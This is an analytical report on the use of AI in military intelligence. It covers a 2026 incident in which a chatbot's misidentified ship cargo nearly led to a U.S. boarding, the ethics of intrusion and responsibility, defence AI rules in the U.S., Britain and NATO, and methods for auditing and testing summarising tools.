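*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that reached the U.S. military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot's answer drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.

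Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were already in the air when officials reexamined the report and found that it was based on a chatbot's mistake. They called off the operation before anyone boarded the ship, and it continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

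At every stage, there was a check that could have stopped the error.

| What happened | The check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest | Open the manifest entry and read what it calls the goods |
| Public and secret material went into one answer | List the sources and ask which of them identifies the goods |
| The chatbot named nuclear weapons components | Look for civilian uses of the goods and ask a specialist in nuclear exports |
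| AI put the finding into the standard format | Mark the identification as a chatbot's, with no human confirmation |
| The report went out across the military | Have somebody other than the author open the originals |
| Forces prepared to board | Examine the evidence again before the aircraft take off |

Officials carried out the last of these checks only after the aircraft had taken off. Opening the manifest entry would have been the easiest check. It could have shown the analyst that the record did not support the chatbot's answer, which would have been enough reason to hold the report back. It would not have proved that the ship was innocent, because smugglers lie on manifests and honest shippers often describe goods vaguely.

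The specialist might have made the biggest difference. Vacuum pumps, some machine tools and certain grades of steel have both ordinary industrial uses and nuclear ones, and export-control officials deal with such items every day. A chatbot given a question about weapons and a list containing one of these items may well connect the two.

The Americans probably had time to ask. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 60 nautical miles in four hours, and aircraft or a warship can follow it for that long without boarding. The delay would matter only if the ship was about to enter a port where the Americans could not reach it.

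### What is still unknown

Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. CNN could not determine whether it was a commercial or government product, though the difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several companies whose AI the Pentagon could have been using by then. Without the model's name and version, outsiders can't tell whether a better model would have avoided the mistake.

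The ship's name and real cargo are also unknown, so it is impossible to judge how bad the chatbot's error was. Mistaking a dual-use pump for a weapons component would be a very different failure from inventing a cargo. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is not known what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew about the error.

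Published accounts disagree about who combined the secret and public material, which matters for the checking procedure. Most describe the chatbot as doing so, but the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst as feeding in the mixture. An analyst who chose the material knew what it contained and could have checked it quickly. If the software fetched the material by itself, the analyst may never have seen some of the evidence for the claim.

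All these accounts go back to a single CNN story based on unnamed sources, so a dozen headlines about the ship are no stronger evidence than one. Some retellings also exaggerated the claim. CNN's sources spoke of components, but TechRadar's headline referred to "nuclear arms on board", and Engadget's summary described a planned boarding as an attack. Journalists repeating a story can lose its qualifications, just as a summarising model can.

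The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and no official seems to have publicly confirmed, denied or explained the incident by early December 2026. The main political response came in September, when three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they asked them to let inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, investigate both this case and the Minab strike. Their letter says Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false report, but CNN reported that an analyst at Special Operations Command sent it out. An investigation would need to settle which command sent it to establish whose release checks failed.

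No procedure can keep every AI error out of released reports. If 50 of a command's 1,000 reports contain a serious AI error and its checks catch 90% of them, five still go out. The senators wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but a more realistic aim is to make sure that the errors that get through are in lower-stakes reports, such as those about berths and weather.

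Congress may get further next year. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to subpoena witnesses and documents (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). It isn't clear whether they will use that power in this case.

### The Yinhe, 1993

American intelligence had wrongly accused a Chinese ship before, without using chatbots. In the summer of 1993, the United States alleged that the container ship Yinhe was bound for Iran with thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make chemical weapons. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which spent about three weeks at sea while governments argued over where it could dock. Inspectors then searched the cargo in the Saudi port of Dammam and found neither chemical. The State Department did not apologise, and said the government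 had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had turned out to be wrong.

The Yinhe incident supports a complaint that Chinese social media users made about the 2026 case. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报), relays their view that the American military was blaming AI for weaknesses its analysis already had. They pointed to the false intelligence on Iraq's weapons and the mistaken bombing of the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. They have a point, since an analyst who believes an unsupported answer has made a human mistake whatever its source, but AI can still make existing weaknesses worse.

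AI may have sped up the mistake. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. There is no public timeline of this case, so the chatbot may have saved the analyst ten minutes or a day. Either way, people made the decision to launch aircraft.

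A properly formatted report used to be a rough sign that somebody had spent time on it, and an analyst filling in the source description by hand might have noticed that there was no good source to describe. When the analyst had AI write up the cargo finding, the report looked the same without that work. Format was never proof of quality, and the accusation against the Yinhe must have looked official too.

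The most important change may be that fewer people looked at the evidence. Without a chatbot, an analyst who didn't recognise an item on a manifest would probably have had to ask somebody, such as a weapons specialist or a customs officer. That conversation served as an expert check even if no rule required it. A chatbot lets an analyst go from the question to a finished report alone. This is partly a guess about the 2026 case, because the public accounts don't show how many people read the report before it went out or whether any of them opened the originals.

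Having more people read the report might not have prevented the Americans' mistake in 1993. Several sources and many officials supported the accusation against the Yinhe, but it was false. The intelligence itself was wrong, so inspectors had to open the containers to disprove it. In 2026 the error arose when the intelligence was turned into a report, so officials could find it by rechecking the evidence while the ship was still at sea.

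The six release checks are therefore much better at catching a chatbot's mistake than a mistake in the original sources. A report can pass all of them and still be as wrong as the one about the Yinhe. This is a good reason to prefer an agreed inspection in port to an armed boarding whenever the ship can be followed to port.

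## Who can be harmed and who is responsible

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, its crew would have been in the most danger, though they had no part in the chatbot's mistake. The people a wrong report could hurt usually can't read it, and many never learn it exists.

### The people affected

A force's own troops depend on the analysis most directly. In the fuel-port example, a false alarm endangers the brigades and the truck drivers, while a missed threat endangers the tanker's crew and the people near the pier. An error in the summary can therefore shift the danger from one group to another without anyone deciding to do so.

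Support tools also monitor a force's own staff. Taddeo and colleagues describe security software that verifies computer users by how they move the mouse, and threat scanners that may have access to files and emails. They warn of a mass-surveillance effect and of extra risks to staff if the data leak. A clerk can't change how their hand moves as easily as they can replace a stolen password. The software might also mistake a clerk with a sprained wrist for an intruder.

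When a system wrongly flags a supplier, the firm may lose its contract and its workers their jobs. Ross Bellaby, who studies intelligence ethics at the University of Sheffield, similarly argues that when economic espionage damages a firm, the harm spreads to its workers, buyers and investors. A wrongly flagged ship may sit in port for a week while its crew wait for an explanation.

The largest group at risk is probably the people whose data an agency collects in bulk, such as everyone who posts about a harbour. They are also the least likely to complain. Soldiers without fuel will tell their headquarters within hours, but a supplier may know only that the orders stopped, and a dock worker will probably never find out that software processed their post about divers. A command that judges its tools by the complaints it receives will therefore miss much of the harm to outsiders.

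### Five groups of ethical challenge

Blanchard and Taddeo looked for the main ethical problems by searching two academic databases, Google Scholar and Scopus, for four phrases about the ethics of AI in intelligence and national security. They selected 153 articles, removed duplicates, reviewed the remaining 131 and drew their themes from 87. They also consulted policy documents, mostly from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They sorted the problems into five groups:

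- Intrusion: analysis can violate the privacy of people who pose no threat.
- Explainability and accountability: if nobody can explain an output, it is harder to hold anyone to account for it.
- Bias: skewed data can lead to wrong conclusions that fall hardest on particular groups.
- Authoritarianism and political security: AI lets a government analyse its citizens' data without paying for many more analysts, which could help authoritarian states and also weaken freedoms in democracies.
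- Collaboration and classification: shared platforms can expose a secret source, or lose the background that analysts normally pass on by talking to each other.

Blanchard and Taddeo's review is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. Little had been written about AI in intelligence analysis at the time, and they drew heavily on work about data collection and predictive policing. They also left out back-office uses of AI, automation bias, and moral responsibility in teams of people and machines. A supply headquarters needs to consider all three, because its threat reports use its office records and its analysts sign what the machines draft.

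### Does a machine intrude if no person looks?

Suppose an agency copies 100,000 messages sent by people who work at the fuel port. Software discards 99,000 of them and passes the rest to analysts. Most people would agree that the agency has intruded on those whose messages the analysts read. It is less clear whether the agency has intruded on those whose messages were all discarded.

Some researchers think AI could protect privacy because analysts would see less of the data. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the intelligence scholar Mark Phythian distinguish potential intrusion, which begins when an agency collects data, from actual intrusion, which requires someone to analyse the data and use them for information. They consider the potential for harm negligible if a computer stores and discards people's messages without their knowledge and no analyst sees the messages. On this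 view, protecting privacy depends heavily on how well the computer filters messages.

Blanchard and Taddeo argue that harm can fall on groups and on the institutions that protect justice, as well as on individuals. If an AI filter passes on mostly messages in one village's dialect, the whole village comes under suspicion even though most of its messages stay unread. People can be harmed whether or not they know about the collection. Blanchard and Taddeo also warn of "data creep", in which an agency that can process more data begins to collect more.

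Data creep can cancel out the benefit of a better filter. The original filter passed 1% of 100,000 messages, so analysts read 1,000. If a new filter passes only 0.5% but the agency now collects 400,000 messages, analysts read 2,000, which doubles the actual intrusion by Omand and Phythian's measure.

British law is closer to Blanchard and Taddeo's position. David Anderson, who reviewed Britain's terrorism legislation from 2011 to 2017, wrote that interference occurs when an agency collects, stores or filters material, "even without human intervention". But these steps are not necessarily equally bad. A 2015 British review of surveillance recommended considering privacy again at each stage. That seems right, since most people would mind a computer deleting their message much less than an officer reading it.

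Omand and Phythian's distinction works reasonably well for a filter that only discards records, but badly for a system that summarises or combines them, because such a system can reveal a person's secret to an analyst who never opens the originals. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, cites research in which postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to re-identify people in anonymous data with 87% accuracy. In another case, researchers identified people in an anonymous Netflix database by comparing it with public film reviews. An AI system could similarly combine a harbour pilot's shifts, purchases and travel, then report that the pilot is probably in debt. This would invade the pilot's privacy even if no person had read the records.

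A better test is whether the processing leads anyone to learn something about a person or act on it. Stored data also remain a risk, since a single search five years later can turn a potential intrusion into an actual one. Deleting the 99,000 messages immediately would make Omand and Phythian's claim of negligible harm much more convincing.

Intrusion can still be justified. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a UK Supreme Court test with four conditions: the aim is important enough, no less intrusive means would achieve it, the intrusion is rationally connected to it, and the intrusion strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Protecting the tanker easily meets the first condition. Copying the port workers' messages probably fails the second, at least until someone has tried reading the public notice about the pier inspection and phoning the harbour master. Blanchard and Taddeo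 want agencies to decide which data are relevant before collecting any, and to choose the less intrusive source when two would be about equally informative.

Consent is a weaker justification than it seems, even for using public posts. Bellaby argues that people who put information online do not agree to let intelligence agencies use it, and that the possible harm calls for informed consent of the kind doctors obtain. This is too strict to work, because asking every dock worker's permission would warn any saboteur among them. *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* describes how the philosopher Michael Skerker uses hypothetical consent to justify collecting records of phone calls. On his view, people would accept a practice if they didn't know whether they would benefit from it or bear its burdens. But a worker in a foreign port bears the burdens and may get none of the protection.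 An agency can also easily claim that people would have agreed, and nobody can check. The case for intruding therefore has to depend mainly on the threat.

### Matching the harm to the threat

Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, defines harm as damage to people's vital interests, which include physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty, self-worth and privacy. These interests can be damaged to different degrees, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for losing another. For example, an agency can't justify taking away all of someone's privacy because the person is physically very safe.

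Six principles, adapted from just war theory, limit the harm:

- Just cause: the threat is serious enough to justify the harm.
- Authority: someone who legitimately represents the community approves the activity.
- Intention: staff use the method for its stated purpose.
- Proportionality: the expected gains outweigh the harm.
- Last resort: staff try less harmful methods first.
- Discrimination: they distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

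Intelligence staff often have to investigate before they know whether there is a threat. Bellaby's solution is a "ladder of escalation", in which staff begin with the least harmful methods and use what they find to decide whether to go further or leave the person alone. Someone only loosely connected with a threat may face low-level checks but not the more intrusive ones.

Bellaby (2026), in *Developing an ethical framework for intelligence-AI*, applies this reasoning to AI. In this framework, the permissible level of harm depends on how grave the threat is, how soon it may arrive, how good the evidence is, and how far the target is responsible for the threat. A second 2026 paper by Bellaby traces how an intrusion progressively deepens across the whole intelligence cycle, through collection, processing and analysis. OwnYourAI's *Developing an Ethical Framework for Intelligence-AI* summarises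 the first paper's scale as five threat levels, from minimal to very high. The details of these levels are less certain than the four factors because OwnYourAI sells AI services and its summary is partly an advertisement.

Suppose a small firm sells hydraulic seals for fuel trucks, and a screening model flags it for sharing an address with a barred company. Bad seals could injure drivers, so the threat is fairly grave. The next delivery is six weeks away. The only evidence is the address, and nobody has connected the owner with any wrongdoing. The table shows how this low-level case might develop.

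| What staff know | Threat level | Steps that fit | Steps that go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm shares an address with a barred company | Low | Check the public company register and ask the firm about the address | Build a profile of the owner or cancel all orders |
| The seals also fail a test, and their certificates are false | Medium | Research the firm's directors and business contacts, and hold the suspect parts | Search the private lives of its workers |
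| Reliable evidence shows that a director is knowingly sending bad seals for an operation next week | High | Identify and watch those involved, and stop deliveries | Screen everyone of the director's nationality |

The gradual approach matters more when a command screens many firms. Suppose a command has 2,000 suppliers, 10 of them dishonest, and the model flags 8 of the dishonest firms and 100 honest ones. If the honest firms have 25 workers each, dropping every flagged supplier would hurt honest firms that employ 2,500 people in total.

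Checking the register takes ten minutes per firm, or 18 hours for all 108. If this clears 80 honest firms, 28 remain. Testing parts from those 28 takes three hours per firm, or 84 hours, and might clear 18 more honest firms. After 102 hours of work, the command would be left with 8 dishonest firms and 2 honest ones. This assumes that no dishonest firm passes the checks. A careful one might, and then the truck drivers would bear the risk.

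According to OwnYourAI, the framework's scale rules out profiling at the low level, but a model that scores named suppliers is already profiling them. A reasonable solution for companies is to have firms that bid for military contracts agree in advance to checks on listed records, such as their ownership and deliveries. That agreement wouldn't cover an owner's family or medical history, which staff would need a much stronger reason to check.

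A more basic objection is that intelligence isn't war. Most suppliers are civilians, and comparing them with attackers could make harsh measures seem too acceptable. *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* identifies significant limitations in the just war approach. Bellaby replies that intelligence isn't police work either, because it concerns threats to whole communities, and that the principles have to be adapted. For a flagged supplier, the framework is most useful as a limit on how far staff may go, but it is a poor substitute for ordinary fairness, such as hearing the firm's side.

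Secrecy makes a fair hearing difficult. Bellaby points out that people often don't know that an intelligence system has classified them, so they can't appeal. The buyer can usually give the firm a reason, such as an address that matches a barred company's, without revealing a secret. If the reason itself is secret, an official with security clearance who didn't make the original decision could examine it on the firm's behalf.

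### Six people in the chain

Suppose, in the tanker example, that one analyst has ten minutes to approve the AI summary and cannot see the original items. According to the summary, four sources confirm the threat. The analyst signs, the releasing officer sends it on, and the commander turns the tanker away. A driver dies on the dangerous road. Afterwards, somebody finds the inspection notice and learns that the four reports came from one informant.

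At least six people or organisations contributed to the decision.

| Role | What they controlled | What they could not control or know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Its training, and what users learn about its weaknesses | How this headquarters would use it |
| Vendor of the summarising tool | The search, the citations and the sales claims | Whether the reports were accurate |
| Owner of the data | Dates, corrections and links between repeated reports | What the model would do with them |
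| Analyst | Whether to sign, and with what warning | The contents of the original items |
| Releasing officer | Whether the summary went out, and in what form | How the model had produced it |
| Commander | The deadline, the staffing and the ship's route | Whether the threat was real |

Assigning responsibility among so many contributors is difficult, which the European think tank interface calls the "many hands" problem. Each of the six can truthfully point to something another did. After the Minab strike, for instance, Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether Palantir should have warned users that the data could be stale.

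### Is the person who signs responsible?

The simplest rule is that whoever signs the report is responsible for it. Everyone then knows whom to ask when something goes wrong, and the analyst has a reason to be careful. The rule also stops people from blaming a machine, which can't be held accountable. Taddeo and colleagues agree that only humans are morally responsible for what military AI systems do.

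The rule is unfair to the analyst, who had ten minutes for a review that would properly take 36. Even with all day, the analyst couldn't have checked anything without the original items. The analyst therefore lacked the information required by the Defense Innovation Board's scheme, which Taddeo and colleagues describe. It makes commanders and operators responsible only insofar as they have suitable training and enough information about the system and the situation.

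A signature can also make a report look safer than it is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies a system as "human-in-the-loop" if a person approved or carried out each output before it took effect. The tanker summary would probably qualify because the analyst approved it, even without really checking it.

The analyst still bears some blame, because ten minutes was enough to write "I could not check this against the sources". An analyst who signs without that warning is responsible for misleading the commander about the review, but not for the model's errors or for the impossible deadline. If the analyst asked for access and a superior ordered them to sign anyway, the superior bears most of the blame for the misleading signature.

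### Is anyone responsible?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion because they think a person is responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and nobody in the chain could foresee or control the whole result. The developer had never heard of the tanker, the analyst couldn't open the sources, and the commander relied on a report that looked sound. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Taddeo and colleagues consider it a problem for every military use of AI, but most worrying where the system can kill.

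This argument explains why blaming only the analyst is wrong, but it goes too far. People can be responsible for their part in a result without controlling all of it. Someone chose the ten-minute deadline and someone decided not to give the analyst access to the originals. They could have foreseen that nobody would then check the summary, however opaque the model was.

A real gap in responsibility could remain if the headquarters had tested the tool well, the analyst had enough time and opened every source, and a rare translation error still got through. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the headquarters would still owe the driver's family an explanation and support because it chose to use the tool and benefited from it.

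A law can also set in advance who is responsible for an accident. As interface notes, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from a car's human occupant to the manufacturer or software developer above a certain level of autonomy. An army can't fully copy this rule, because it has far more control than a passenger does. It chooses the data, the staff and the deadline, and decides how to use the analysis.

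### Assigning responsibility in advance

The most convincing position is that responsibility is shared and that an armed force must assign it before using the system. Ulgen warns in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI* that AI can break the link between a harm and the people who caused it unless some human is responsible throughout design, development and deployment. Britain's defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, promises "defined roles and responsibilities", which is useful only if each duty is assigned to a named person.

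Taddeo and colleagues recommend combining two ways of assigning responsibility. The "linear" approach follows the chain of command, while the "radial" approach spreads responsibility through the network of people involved without first requiring proof of fault, partly to give them all a reason to improve the system. Taddeo and colleagues also criticise the Defense Innovation Board's scheme because commanders might come to see failures as the developers' problem, given that most unintended results can be traced to some choice in design or development.

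When six people share a vague duty, each may assume that another has done the checking. The remedy is to give each duty to one person. One person's responsibility also need not reduce another's. If the vendor hid a known fault and the commander knowingly allowed no time for checks, each is fully responsible for their own failure.

Blanchard and Taddeo recommend an audit protocol that links each requirement to the person best placed to meet it. Its four roles are top management, product owner, project manager and data scientist, so a headquarters would have to add the analyst, the releasing officer and the commander, who make the decisions closest to the harm.

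Anyone given a duty also needs the means to carry it out. If an analyst must check key claims, someone has to provide the sources and the time. When these are missing, the duty passes to the person who could have provided them. This fits Bellaby's view that oversight should increase with the possible harm, and that blame should rest more securely with those in charge.

Under this arrangement, the analyst with ten minutes would mark the summary "unchecked, no access to sources" and return it. The releasing officer would have to find someone with access or send it on with that warning. The commander could allow more time or accept the risk. Accepting it might be right if the ship had to turn within minutes, but the commander would know that nobody had verified the four sources and would be responsible for relying on them.

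The arrangement also needs to protect the analyst afterwards. Blanchard and Taddeo report that Vogel and colleagues proposed giving analysts a way to seek redress when an agency unfairly holds them accountable for an algorithm's bias. The same protection should apply when the AI fabricates a claim or the deadline is impossible to meet. Without it, an analyst who expects to be blamed either way has little reason to mark a summary "unchecked" when the commander wants it in ten minutes.

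## Rules, testing, training and audit

A headquarters has to decide before a crisis what counts as a check, how long it should take and who may skip it. Otherwise, an analyst cannot return the tanker summary marked "unchecked". National rules settle some of these questions but leave a surprising number to the unit.

### The rules in late 2026

American officials told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying AI output, according to Outlook India. Different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules. The Indian Express, relaying the same CNN story, adds that this leaves room for innovation as well as error. Some variation is reasonable, because a single rule for every task would be too strict for berth notices or too lax for suspicious cargoes. But an officer who receives a report from another command can't tell which rules the sender followed. A common minimum,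 such as a requirement to open the original source for any claim that could lead to the use of force, would still let units experiment with everything else.

| Rules | Do they bind? | Do they cover support work? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. defence AI principles (2020) | As policy, without specific tests | Yes | The Pentagon's own AI office, and sometimes Congress's auditors |
| U.S. defence AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes, throughout the department | Yes, including intelligence and office work | Pentagon leaders, mainly on speed and impact |
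| U.S. intelligence agencies' AI principles (2020) | As guidance, though the analytic standards bind separately | Yes, in the agencies' own work | Each agency |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, with room for exceptions | Yes, apart from low-risk office tools | A senior officer in each organisation, and the ministry |
| NATO principles (2021) | Politically, not legally | Yes | Each member country |

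Lopez, in *Pentagon Adopts Five Principles Of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, lists the American defence principles, which apply to combat and noncombat uses:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data sources.
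- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and staff test it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Under the reliability principle, an analyst shouldn't ask a chatbot to identify nuclear cargo unless somebody has approved and tested it for that job.

The principles still seem to apply, but with less force. The Department of Defense reaffirmed them in a 2021 memo, and a 2025 department instruction on public affairs still cited them. The January 2026 strategy doesn't mention them. A Senate bill on autonomous weapons refers to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If enacted, it would keep that version in force for the bill's purposes even if the Pentagon rewrote the principles.

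The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects to see how well the Pentagon was following its own guidance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the six tenets the Pentagon issued in 2021 to put its principles into practice. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the finished system. Most projects had taken at least initial steps, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets have so little force because they are ultimately just a memo.

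Military Times reports that the office in charge of these tenets had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. Its working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The January strategy has much more force behind it, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth uses it to give orders, with deadlines, to every part of what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). Hegseth wants three million staff to have commercial models, at all classification levels, and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy lists testing among possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in statute, presumably including the 2020 principles.

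Hegseth also redefines "Responsible AI" as models without ideological "tuning" and without vendors' limits on lawful military uses. Future funding for AI tools is to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A summarising tool that thousands of analysts open every day would do well on usage even if it removed words that express uncertainty, such as "may", from their reports.

The Pentagon has written specific rules for AI-generated code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats such code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review it about as rigorously as code that people write, a person must approve any change to critical safety or security functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. The same rules, applied to claims instead of code, would be a decent standard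 for intelligence reports. They would have required a person to approve the chatbot's identification of the Chinese ship's cargo.

The rules that bind the American intelligence agencies are harder to identify from outside. ODNI published AI ethics principles for them in 2020, with a list of questions for staff to consider, but it isn't clear how much weight these carry now. The directive on analytic standards most plainly applies, because it covers a finished report however the analyst produced it.

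Britain's rules are the most detailed of the five. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice. It applies to logistics planning and image recognition for intelligence. Common AI office assistants are exempt if the material they produce carries little risk, though users still have to check it. A clerk could therefore use an assistant to draft a berth request under the exemption, but the directive would apply to an analyst who used the same assistant to assess a threat to the pier.

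Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The organisation's board must also send one of the ministry's top officials a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. That official or a minister must approve the most dangerous uses. The ministry must also label products that AI helped to make, and it disclosed that AI had helped write the directive's foreword.

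A weakness of the British risk ratings is that staff rate the risk that would remain if safeguards worked as intended. A summarising tool whose main safeguard is a human reviewer could therefore get a low rating even if a tired analyst finishes the review in 90 seconds. It would be better to base the rating on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

The directive is also less strict than its "musts" suggest. The ministry calls it an "aiming point", and staff who can't comply may instead assess and manage the extra risk. When AI supports a risky decision, an expert "should" check the output, but this is not required. The ministry promised in November 2024 to review the directive at least every two years, so a new version is due about now.

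NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Each country applies them through its own rules. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard. Such a standard could help with the allied report about the port, which the ally may have written using AI under rules the headquarters has never read. Until the standard exists, the quickest check is to phone the ally and ask.

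### When principles conflict

Taddeo and colleagues' five principles from 2021 overlap with the Pentagon's, but they start with whether to use AI at all. For the tool that summarises the 600 items, they mean roughly this:

- Justified and overridable uses: the headquarters has a good reason to use the tool here, and the commander can overrule or drop it.
- Just and transparent systems and processes: the tool doesn't treat a dialect as suspicious, and people can trace how a report came about.
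- Human moral responsibility: people answer for the result.
- Meaningful human control: the analysts have enough time and information to change the outcome.
- Reliable AI systems: somebody has tested the tool for this job and keeps monitoring it.

The main addition is that a use must be justified. The Pentagon requires uses to be well defined, but a well-defined use can still be a bad idea.

All five principles are easy to agree with until two of them conflict. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) compares AI principles to those in a constitution. They are so general that they are likely to conflict in particular cases, and the principles alone cannot resolve those conflicts.

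For example, the headquarters could make the tanker summary traceable by keeping all 600 items and a record of every search, but protecting the dock workers' privacy would mean deleting everything it didn't need. It might compromise by keeping the items behind each key claim for five years and the rest for 60 days. That would leave enough time to check a sample of the items the ranking hid. A senior officer with a lawyer's advice is better placed to set the 60-day limit than an analyst on a night shift.

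Blanchard and colleagues find trade-offs of this kind in five areas: how an organisation divides a system's life cycle into stages, whom it consults, what it wants accountability to achieve, what its audits require, and how it makes systems transparent and traceable. Consultation is especially difficult in intelligence. Port workers could point out harms that no officer would think of, but asking them might reveal that the headquarters reads their posts.

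Blanchard and colleagues criticise the Pentagon's guidance for leaving ethical decisions to project staff, who may know little about ethics. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has teams answer questions such as "have you clearly defined tasks?" but gives no criteria for a good answer. An Australian method helps by assigning a specific person to each ethical risk, but Blanchard and colleagues find that it doesn't explain how to turn a principle into a requirement either.

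They don't rank the principles, because they think each organisation should do that with the people its systems affect. A headquarters therefore has to set its own ranking. It can start with a one-page list of the conflicts it expects between principles, who decides each one, and the reasons for each decision.

### An ethics audit, step by step

Ethics-based auditing is a structured check of whether an organisation's systems and conduct match the principles it has adopted. Blanchard and Taddeo recommend a protocol that Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2022, with 40 items in six stages. For the summarising tool, an audit might go like this:

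1. Governance: leaders write down the values the tool has to respect and name the people responsible for them.
2. Design: the tool's owner defines its purpose and how well it must perform. Summarising port notices is on the list, and identifying weapons components isn't.
3. Development: staff record where the model and its data came from. With a commercial model, they will depend heavily on what the vendor is willing to disclose.
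4. Evaluation: testers try ordinary and extreme cases, record how the tool fails, and decide whether it is fit to use.
5. Operation: somebody monitors the tool's accuracy, handles complaints and controls updates.
6. Retirement: the headquarters decides what happens to the stored data and how the people who relied on the tool will work without it.

At each stage, the auditor should ask for the policy and for evidence that staff follow it. Suppose a manager shows the auditor a written rule that staff must check 20 summaries every week. If the auditor picks ten weeks at random and finds records for only six, the item fails, even if the policy is good.

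A total score can hide serious gaps. A unit that meets 38 of 40 items scores 95%, but the two missing items might be retesting after updates and a way to report errors. Blanchard and colleagues warn that measuring compliance only with numbers is likely to make it superficial. The auditor should also read some of the summaries and talk to the analysts without their commander present.

The protocol was a response to the European Union's AI Act. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army would be adopting the protocol voluntarily. A full audit takes one person 80 hours, or two working weeks, at two hours an item. That seems reasonable once a year for a tool that summarises threats, but excessive for one that formats berth requests.

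The auditor should come from outside the chain of command that wants the tool to succeed. The GAO exposed problems that the Pentagon's own office had left unsolved, but it relied partly on what 10 officials chose to report. An army's auditors can check more because they have access to the logs.

### Testing on the unit's own reports

An acceptance test decides whether a unit will use a tool. A vendor's score isn't enough, because the vendor probably didn't test the tool on tired drivers' debriefs or local port notices. The headquarters could build its own test from 200 questions about closed cases, with answers that analysts have confirmed, and set the pass marks before anyone runs the tool. Wrong dates, omissions and uncertain claims stated as fact each need a separate pass mark, since a good average can hide a bad result on one. The headquarters should also keep the answers from the vendor,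 who might otherwise train the next model on them.

Testing must also compare the tool's errors with those of analysts working without it. The UK Ministry of Defence allows staff to argue that a system is acceptable if its risk is no greater than that of the method it replaces. Suppose analysts working by hand leave out a statement of uncertainty in 3% of cases, and the tool does so in 2%. The tool's errors would still matter, but they would be a poor reason to reject it.

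Updates require another test, because a model that is better overall may be worse at something it used to do well. Suppose the old model answered 180 of the 200 questions correctly and the new one answers 186, fixing 16 old mistakes but making 10 new ones. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. If eight of the 10 new mistakes involve leaving out a hedge, the headquarters should keep the old model for threat reports.

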